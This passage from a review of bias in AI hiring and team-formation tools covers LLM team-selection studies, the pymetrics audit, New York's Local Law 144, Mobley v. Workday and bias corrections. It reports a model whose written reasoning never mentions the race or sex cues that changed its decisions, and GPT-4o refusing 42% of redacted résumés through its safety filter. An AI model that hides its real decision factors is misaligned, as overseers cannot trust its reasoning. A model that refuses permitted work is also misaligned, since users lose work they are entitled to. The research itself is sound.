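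Other work from the same group at the University of Windsor in Canada changes the training itself. A model normally receives a penalty of −ln(p) for each real team member, where p is the probability it gave that person. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. Saeedi and Fani describe a "female-advocate" version that increases the penalty for overlooking a woman who was on the team. Suppose the developers multiply that penalty by w, and a woman was on a share q of the relevant past teams. The probability that minimises the model's total penalty is then:

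p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If she was on 2% of the teams and w is 5, her probability rises from 0.02 to 0.09, which ranks her above a man who was on 5% of them. The method also raises the probabilities of some randomly chosen women who weren't on the team in question. Its developers report more diverse teams with no loss of accuracy on a dataset with extreme gender imbalance. The random step could recommend women who don't suit the project, and a test against past teams can't distinguish them from suitable women whom past teams overlooked.

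Saeedi and Fani also describe a training method meant to reduce bias toward popular people. It starts with the popular people, who are easy to predict, and gradually puts more emphasis on the others.

### When a language model picks the members

*Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?* (Nakano, Shimari and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 chose six software developers from sets of eight profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each set had two people each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland. Over 100 runs, GPT-4 chose about 81% of the Nigerian and Polish candidates, 75% of the Indians and 65% of the Americans.

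The researchers then swapped the stated locations and left the rest of each profile unchanged. GPT-4 had chosen both Nigerian candidates in 63% of runs, but it chose both in 74% when their profiles gave an American location. The American location seems to have helped, even though profiles from real Americans did worst. Comparing only selection rates by country would have suggested a bias against Americans and hidden the advantage of an American location.

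In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) extended this design to pronouns and to three low-cost models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sorted 1,000 GitHub profiles into 100 groups of ten, with two people from each of five countries. Each model chose six people from every group and assigned each person a task. It repeated this ten times per group, producing 1,000 teams per model and 3,000 in total.

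Parziale and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of selection (the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen). They adjusted for details in the biographies, such as length, education and the technologies mentioned.

| Comparison | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| They/them against he/him | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| She/her against he/him | 0.79 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
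| Nigeria against the US | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| Brazil against the US | No clear difference | 1.54 | 1.43 |

If a comparable he/him candidate had a 60% chance of selection, a they/them candidate would have about a 4% chance with GPT-4o-mini or Claude and a 20% chance with DeepSeek. A she/her candidate would have a 54% chance with GPT-4o-mini. If a comparable American candidate had a 60% chance, a Nigerian candidate would have a 68 to 70% chance, depending on the model.

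The paper's introduction states that Nigerian candidates and those with she/her pronouns were less likely to be selected. But its results show higher odds of selection for Nigerian candidates in all three models, and a penalty for she/her pronouns in only one.

The penalty for they/them is very large and appears in every model, so it deserves a follow-up. But the researchers did not test the same profile with different pronouns, and their adjustments may have missed other differences in the biographies of people who list they/them. The analysis also treats the ten decisions about each person as if they concerned ten separate people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. For very rare pronouns, the method gives no usable estimate. Claude's odds ratio for people who accept any pronouns was 72,306, with an uncertainty range from zero to infinity.

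The models' selections didn't seem especially good either. Each additional year of stated experience lowered a candidate's odds of selection by 3 to 5%, while mentioning a communication platform raised them by 67 to 339%. A developer who mentions such a platform in a short biography might be selected over a more experienced one who doesn't.

### Who gets which work

Both who joins a team and what work they do there matter, because the work affects what people learn and which jobs they can get next. Parziale and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Treude and Hata of which pronouns a language model associated with 56 software engineering tasks. The study found that the model linked "he" to testing in 100% of cases but to eliciting requirements (finding out what users need) in only 6%.

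Parziale and colleagues used the same 56 tasks, grouped into 15 categories, and compared how often the models assigned each category instead of coding. They write in their discussion that she/her profiles disproportionately received clerical, communicative or supportive tasks, but several of their estimates show the opposite. Relative to coding, DeepSeek and Claude gave she/her candidates clerical tasks much less often than he/him candidates, and DeepSeek also gave she/her candidates fewer supportive tasks. All three models gave she/her candidates fewer requirements tasks, the opposite of what Treude and Hata's result would suggest.

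Women may still have lost out, because all three models also gave she/her candidates fewer organisational tasks relative to coding (ratios of 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for Claude). Organisational tasks include project management, which can lead to promotion. GPT-4o-mini and Claude also gave Nigerian candidates organisational tasks less than half as often as American candidates, again relative to coding.

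The largest ratios in the study are the least reliable. DeepSeek was 48 times as likely to give they/them candidates a "software" task rather than a coding task as it was for he/him candidates, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio for he/they candidates and clerical tasks was 30. These figures probably rest on very few people, especially since DeepSeek seldom selected they/them candidates. The researchers also estimated hundreds of ratios, so some would look significant by chance.

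Better evidence on roles comes from Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to divide classes of 28 invented students into teams for core development, interface design, databases and quality assurance. They used 140 names common among men or women in seven countries, and moved the names between sets of qualifications to separate the effect of a name from that of a skill. Each model made 11,200 assignments.

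When the models had only names, they sorted students heavily by sex. Men's odds of being assigned to interface design rather than core development were 0.12 times women's with GPT-4.1, 0.05 times with DeepSeek and less than 0.01 times with GPT-5.2. They also sorted by apparent nationality. For example, all three were more likely to put students with Nigerian names in quality assurance, and those with South Korean names in interface design, than students with Chinese names.

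Information about skills helped a great deal. The researchers gave each student skills that suited two of the four teams, and the models chose one of those two in 99.2% of cases. But when a student's skills suited both core development and interface design, all three models still chose core development more often for men. Men's odds of being put there were 2.53 times women's with GPT-4.1, 2.81 times with GPT-5.2 and 1.43 times with DeepSeek. If each model put half of these women in core development, the shares of men put there would be 72%, 74% and 59%, respectively.

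A teacher would struggle to notice this, because each student's team suits her skills and the pattern appears only across many assignments. It could also feed back into later decisions, since a woman who spends the project on interfaces will have more interface work on her next profile.

These findings are compatible with the slight preference for women in many résumé tests. A model can recommend women for interviews more often than men and still assign them to roles as designers rather than core developers. An employer that uses one tool for both decisions needs to check them separately. Removing names from the request and stating the criteria for each role are simple precautions.

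### What a fair team would look like

The simplest definition of a fair team is one with equal numbers from each group. Barnabò, Leonardi and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Fair Team Formation in Online Labour Marketplaces*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the team includes worker i and 0 if it doesn't, let cᵢ be that worker's cost, and let kᵢ be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The task is then to:

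minimise Σ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ kᵢxᵢ = 0, with at least one team member for every required skill.

A balanced team may not exist. If a project needs at least three people and the pool has only one woman, no balanced team can do it. Even finding out whether one exists can be very hard. Suppose all the workers with useful skills are men, and the pool also contains five women without any of those skills. A balanced team is possible only if five or fewer men can cover the whole project. Checking this is a version of the set cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Barnabò and colleagues proved that this makes it just as hard to guarantee a balanced team whose cost is within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible.

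They therefore tried four practical shortcuts on data from Freelancer.com, with 1,211 workers and 600 different projects. The balanced teams typically cost about twice a mathematical lower bound, and mostly no more than four times. No real team may be able to reach that bound, so these ratios don't show how much balancing the teams added to the cost. The researchers also assigned workers to the two groups at random, so the cost could be higher or lower in a real market, where skills and pay may differ between men and women.

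One of the shortcuts finds a cheap team with the required skills, then adds the cheapest workers from whichever group has fewer members until the numbers are equal. If the project needs a programmer and an accountant and the cheapest are both men, the algorithm adds two women who may have no skill the project needs. The team meets the definition, but the women might have nothing useful to do. Another shortcut avoids some of this problem by alternating between the groups, each time choosing the person with the lowest cost per skill that the team still lacks.

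Sahlgren and Laitinen (2020) object in *Algorithmic Fairness and its Limits in Group-Formation* that equal representation can be unfair to individuals, because it does not guarantee that the most suitable people are selected. Equal representation can also hide a gap within a group, as an overall impact ratio can. For example, a tool could fill the places for women without ever selecting a woman of colour.

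As with shortlists, equal numbers within a team can conflict with an equal chance of being picked. Suppose a firm with 160 men and 40 women picks three men and three women at random for a team. Each woman has a 7.5% chance of a place and each man a 1.9% chance. Whether this favours women depends on the project. A place on a prestigious product launch is an advantage, but a place on an unpaid committee is a burden, and each woman is four times as likely as each man to be given it.

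When an organisation forms several teams at once, fairness can also mean that no project gets all the best people. *Fair Team Recommendations for Multidisciplinary Projects* (Machado and Stefanidis, 2019) scores how well each team's skills match its project and tries to minimise the differences between teams' scores. Its main method adds one person to each project in turn. Suppose six people would contribute 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 points to either of two projects. Filling one team of three first gives scores of 27 and 18, while alternating between the projects gives 24 and 21.

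In tests with 7,428 researchers, picking members in rounds made the teams more equal with little effect on the total score. But this kind of fairness applies to projects, so all the women could still end up in one team. Sahlgren and Laitinen add that teams can be perfectly equal even if all of them are badly suited to their work.

A fair division of work matters after the team has formed. Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest that each person should have a reasonable workload and that workloads should be roughly equal across teams. The results on roles suggest also checking whether men and women with the same skills get the same kinds of task. For example, a tool could form a team of three men and three women with equal hours but assign all the core development to the men.

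A tool can misapply any of these definitions if it has poor information about people. Biased performance ratings can distort team recommendations just as they distort hiring scores. Sahlgren and Laitinen point out that some systems match people by Myers-Briggs personality type, although researchers dispute whether that test is reliable or valid.

People's own wishes may also matter. One test is whether anyone would prefer someone else's assignment, but Sahlgren and Laitinen argue that some preferences deserve more weight than others. For example, seniority might entitle someone to choose a project first, but wanting to work only with people of one's own sex or ethnic group may not be a legitimate claim.

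They also distinguish which team would be best from who has the right to decide. A manager may have the authority to impose a balanced team, but volunteers may be entitled to choose their own members, even if an algorithm could find a fairer combination. An association that represents one minority may also have good reasons not to be diverse in that respect.

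## Do audits and lawsuits catch biased tools in use?

Audits and lawsuits have so far caught few biased hiring tools. The strongest evidence of bias in a working tool comes from academic researchers who obtained a vendor's records. New York City has required employers to audit their tools since 2023, but its rules allow audits that would hide the gaps those researchers found, and the city has done little to enforce them. In the best-known lawsuit, against the software company Workday, no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

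### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Pymetrics trained each model on a client's current employees. If those employees were mostly white, and some game results differed on average between racial groups, the model could learn to favour white applicants. Pymetrics therefore aimed to adjust every model to avoid adverse impact. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had built this aim into the training as a constraint. Training with such a constraint generally means finding the weights that best identify current employees while keeping the groups' selection rates close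 together.

Overall, this seems to have worked. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics' own researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, as is done under US guidelines. The table counts only the gaps that were still significant after the researchers corrected for testing many positions.

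| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions drew a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Correcting for chance results reduced the count from 136 positions to 82, and no more than about four of those are likely to be due to chance.

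If the models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group in each of these 82 positions, they would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications. That is 29 more per hundred, compared with a gap of less than six per hundred across all positions, so Black applicants' disadvantage seems to have been concentrated in a minority of jobs. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations, or 25 per hundred applications to the affected positions.

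Combining results for similar jobs hid adverse impact almost as much as combining results for all jobs. Among computing and mathematical jobs, 17% of the positions examined had adverse impact against Black applicants, but the impact ratio for the whole group was 0.81. Architecture and engineering, with eight positions, was the only occupational group in which Black applicants' overall ratio fell below 0.8. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

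Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so they can't say why the gaps remained after its adjustments. One possible reason is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people pymetrics had used to check the model. If so, a vendor's test before release can't replace a check on the actual applicants.

### What the pymetrics records leave open

Bommasani and colleagues could not test 974 positions, more than half of the total, for adverse impact against Black applicants because too few applicants were of known race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, which is likely, since some of the untested positions probably had it too. The share of positions affected could still be higher or lower than 10.6%, because employers that collect data on race may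 differ from those that don't.

Adverse impact is not the same as illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify the gap in selection rates. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job or of whether the game scores predicted good work. They also couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

Many of the applications may have fallen outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable way to spot large gaps, but it would not have been the legal test for all of these applicants.

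The records also end in 2022, just as language models were becoming widely available. Another company bought pymetrics in August of that year, and its models may have changed since. A tool that scores games may also behave quite differently from one that reads résumés. The records are evidence of how one vendor's models behaved up to 2022 and a reason for caution about how other vendors report their results, but they can't show how common adverse impact is in the tools on sale in 2026.

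### Rejection by every employer

A person who applies to four employers that use the same vendor may receive four closely related judgements. Pymetrics reused each applicant's stored game results, and 12 of its games were the same for every position. Different employers also shared 42 of its models, so an applicant to two of those employers could get the same score twice.

Bommasani and colleagues measured how often the models rejected someone from every position they applied to, which they call systemic rejection. They compared this with the rate they would expect if the decisions were independent. For an applicant to k positions, where s₁ is the selection rate of the first position and so on, the expected rate is:

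P(rejected by all) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The models' average rejection rate was 41.8%. If their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), but 10% were. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, though that is only about 21 of 522 people.

These figures could partly reflect who keeps applying. Someone who gets a job usually stops looking, so the people who reach a tenth application may be those the models tend to reject. To avoid this problem, the researchers took a random sample of applicants, and pymetrics ran a simulation in which 495 models scored the stored game results of 939 of them. Every person passed at least 52 of the models. But people don't apply everywhere, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared other applicants with the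 ones that person had actually faced. A person would have had to apply through 25 of these models to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in the large 2022 audit of US employers by Kline, Rose and Walters, but found that applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. They therefore suggest that repeated rejection above that rate may be distinctive of centralised screening by algorithm.

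This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 2022 audit used invented applicants whose résumés were meant to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. Real applicants do differ in quality, and separate human recruiters would probably agree about some of them too. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that have no vendor in common.

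Repeated rejection isn't always a mistake, since some people may be poorly suited to every job they try, but employers that share software also share its mistakes. If four recruiters make different mistakes, an applicant underrated by one still has a chance with the other three. If all four employers use the same game and it scores her too low, that result can count against her at every one. Few people in these records faced this, because 84% applied through pymetrics only once. A larger vendor could affect many more. As of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software.

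### What New York makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to make such gaps public. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply.

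The yearly bias audit must be independent, so the auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or employer. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for each combination of the two. The employer publishes those figures on its website with the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the date it began to use the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

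The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.58 for white applicants. An employer that published those figures would have met its duty to audit and publish, although it could still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

An audit can combine data from several employers, which matters more for the pymetrics pattern. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rules don't require separate figures for each employer or job.

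### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

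Readers could learn little from many of the audits. In 62% of them, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which jobs the tool had screened for. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results for HireVue tools, probably because they drew on the same analysis. An applicant reading one of these reports would not know how much of the data came from that employer. Some auditors used invented test data instead of real applications. One generated the scores at random, so its results don't measure how the tool treats applicants.

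Missing data made even the basic ratios doubtful. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. To see how much this mattered, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the applicants with missing data belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in a group were selected and another 100 applicants gave no race. If all of those 100 belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% (none of them selected) to 75% (all selected). With limits calculated this way, 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants won't all come from one group. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as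 the applicants whose race was known, the figure fell to 28%.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched employers' websites in the law's first months and found audit reports for about 5% of the employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has decided that its tool isn't covered. Of the impact ratios they found, 96% were above 0.8, and they suspected that employers were publishing favourable audits and withholding the others. An audit with a low ratio could be evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to break the publication rule.

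### Weak enforcement

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She also said it had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering the two years to June 2025, found one reason for the lack of complaints. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's complaint line to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they haven't been told about, so a system that relies on complaints will miss employers that don't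 give the required notice.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits, and found at least 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one problem. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

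DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts bias audits. The agency promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

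Enforcement may become stricter under the city's new administration. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the agency has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. DCWP can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but those audits could still combine data from many jobs.

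### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force an employer or vendor to hand over records it would never publish. The most important test of this in AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley brought in 2023 in a federal court in California. Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). His federal claims rest on disparate impact (Proskauer, 2025, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*), so he doesn't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

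The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him file a new version, which it then refused to dismiss (Holland & Knight, 2025). On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 or over opt in. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this (Bloomberg Government, 2025). He had to allege a common policy, and the court accepted Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as one. In July 2025, the court declined to remove some workers from the collective (Elletson, 2025).

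Workday has also questioned the legal basis of the age claim. By April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether an appeals court should immediately decide if federal age-discrimination law permits this disparate-impact claim (Mealey's, 2026, *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal*). In June 2026 the judge refused another request to dismiss claims. She ruled that claims under California law could proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In these rulings, the court decided whether the case may continue and for whom, but did not find that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

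On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Workday says these classes could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes and links to both filings. Judge Lin is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

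Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that the applicants' situations differ too much to be handled in one case. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people.

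The pymetrics records give both sides some support. Adverse impact varied greatly between positions, which fits Workday's argument that a single verdict for all employers would be misleading. But the records also show that one vendor's method can produce adverse impact in dozens of jobs, which a person suing one employer over one job would never discover.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts will mostly describe rejections whether or not the software had any effect. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and check whether the gap in selection rates between older and younger people was wider at employers that used the features.

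Neither side seems able to make that comparison for age yet. Workday says the data it has handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. After more than three years, the case faces the same obstacle as the New York audits and the pymetrics study, because nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each group.

### Legal duties elsewhere

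US federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact liability. An executive order put it under scrutiny in 2025, and the moves against the four-fifths guidelines followed in 2026. The EEOC had backed Mobley's case, according to Bloomberg Government, but applicants with similar claims now have less reason to expect the government's help.

Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). According to Mills (2026), Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Applicants there still have to find evidence of discrimination.

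The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It does the same for systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which could include some team-composition tools. Vendors and employers were due to meet the Act's requirements for these systems from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

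### Which rules would have exposed the pymetrics gaps?

Local Law 144 probably wouldn't have exposed them, even if every employer had obeyed it. An auditor who combined data from a vendor's clients, as in the city's example, would have reported an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The required breakdown by race and sex together wouldn't have helped. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.0% of Black men and 53.0% of Black women, compared with 58.3% of white men, so the ratios for Black men and Black women would both have been about 0.9. An audit of a single employer might have done better, but the average client used pymetrics for 11 positions, and combining them could have hidden a gap in one.

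The federal guidelines were better suited to the task because they treat each job separately. An employer that knew its applicants' race and had checked its own positions could have found the gaps, but it would have had no duty to publish them. The notice and liability rules in Illinois and Connecticut don't produce selection rates, so they would not have revealed the pattern by themselves. The EU's rules might prompt a vendor to look for such gaps as part of managing its risks, but a vendor that tested only combined data could miss them too.

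A lawsuit could have uncovered the pattern if a court had ordered pymetrics to hand over its records. But someone would have had to suspect a problem before suing, and rejected applicants saw only their own results.

New York could fix part of this by requiring impact ratios for each job with enough applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators measure adverse impact by position. Many jobs have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, so a regulator would need a way to combine similar jobs without hiding large differences between them. It could publish the number of positions that fail the test next to the combined figure. For pymetrics, the public would have seen that 82 of 772 positions failed, along with the combined figure of 0.90.

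None of these rules would have revealed that the same people were being rejected repeatedly. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and audits under Local Law 144 report results by group. People whom the models reject everywhere may also share no protected attribute, in which case discrimination law doesn't cover them. Only the vendor, or someone with access to its records, can track a person across employers.

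The vendor gave the researchers access voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, so they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The EU already requires this of very large online platforms.

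## Can a biased tool be corrected, and at what cost?

An employer that finds a gap in its tool's recommendations can hide identifying details from the tool, change how the tool processes those details, reorder its results, or interview more of the applicants for whom its predictions are uncertain. Each correction has worked in at least one test. But they address different problems, and those that do most to diversify a shortlist carry the greatest legal risk in the US.

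### Hiding names and other details

Removing names from résumés prevents a model from using them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each name on their Japanese résumés with a placeholder, women's advantage almost disappeared.

This result was nearly inevitable, because without the names the male and female versions of each résumé were identical. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because of the model's safety filter.

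Real applications contain many other clues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a Singapore study from March 2026, tested 18 models on résumés without names. The researchers took 100 local job advertisements and had a language model write a suitable résumé for each. They made 40 versions of each résumé, keeping the work history and qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. A version for a Malay candidate might list the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque, and one for a man might mention building computers.

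These details revealed the applicant's group almost perfectly. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 for ethnicity from languages alone. It needed more details to identify sex, scoring 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four kinds of detail.

The details also changed the results. In one test, the models compared each version with the original résumé. In another, they scored every version from 1 to 100. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the share of comparisons won, and 6.3 points in how often a group's résumés reached the top score for a job.

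In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, but most recent models favour women when names are the only signal. Hiding names could therefore remove a preference for women and leave a preference for men. The tests differ in too many other ways for this to be certain, but an employer should check the results again after hiding names.

Some of the added details may be relevant to the job, but relevance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin could be useful in a country where 74% of residents are Chinese. However, the researchers excluded advertisements that required a particular language, and the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The researchers also deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the gaps in real hiring could be smaller.

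An applicant's college can reveal their race, but employers can't easily hide education. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges over those linked to two mostly white universities nearby.

### Telling a model to be fair

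An employer can easily add an instruction to ignore race and sex, and this works well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks gave models real IT résumés with different names and tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the request contained little other information, four open models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

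The researchers then kept the instructions but added a company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gaps remained when the researchers deleted them.

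Small changes to the request had large and unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the request also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, without ever mentioning either in its reasoning.

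In the newer Japanese study, Hoffstedde and colleagues also found little benefit from telling five models to disregard each applicant's name and not to infer gender from it. Women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that chance could explain. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

Asking models to explain their answers does not reliably reduce bias either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, when models had to give a short rationale first, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose to 7.2 points in both tests. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically clear pattern.

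### Editing the model's internal representations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer to the next. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to sex, then neutralised both.

They first gave the model invented scenarios about people from different groups and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that separates, for example, text about white people from text about Black people. They then found the midpoint between the groups along that direction. When the model later reads a résumé, the software moves every activation to the midpoint:

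v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. Suppose text about white people averages 1 on the race direction and text about Black people averages 3, so the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, while the rest of each activation stays the same. The software repeats this for sex, at every layer and for every piece of text.

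This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the researchers had found the directions in different material. This is much stronger evidence than the results for instructions. But Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by others, on two smaller models, that removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the request changed.

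Editing the models to correct bias lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Where there had been no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still picked the better of two candidates, an ability that matters more to an employer than general knowledge.

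This edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer could make it to an open model but not to GPT, Claude or Gemini through their ordinary interfaces. The study also covered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

Equal treatment in this sense may reduce diversity. The models had favoured Black and female candidates, so removing that preference would put fewer of them on the shortlist. An employer should decide whether it wants equal treatment or a more diverse shortlist before choosing a correction.

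### Reordering the results

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the best-known example of re-ranking in hiring, LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters.

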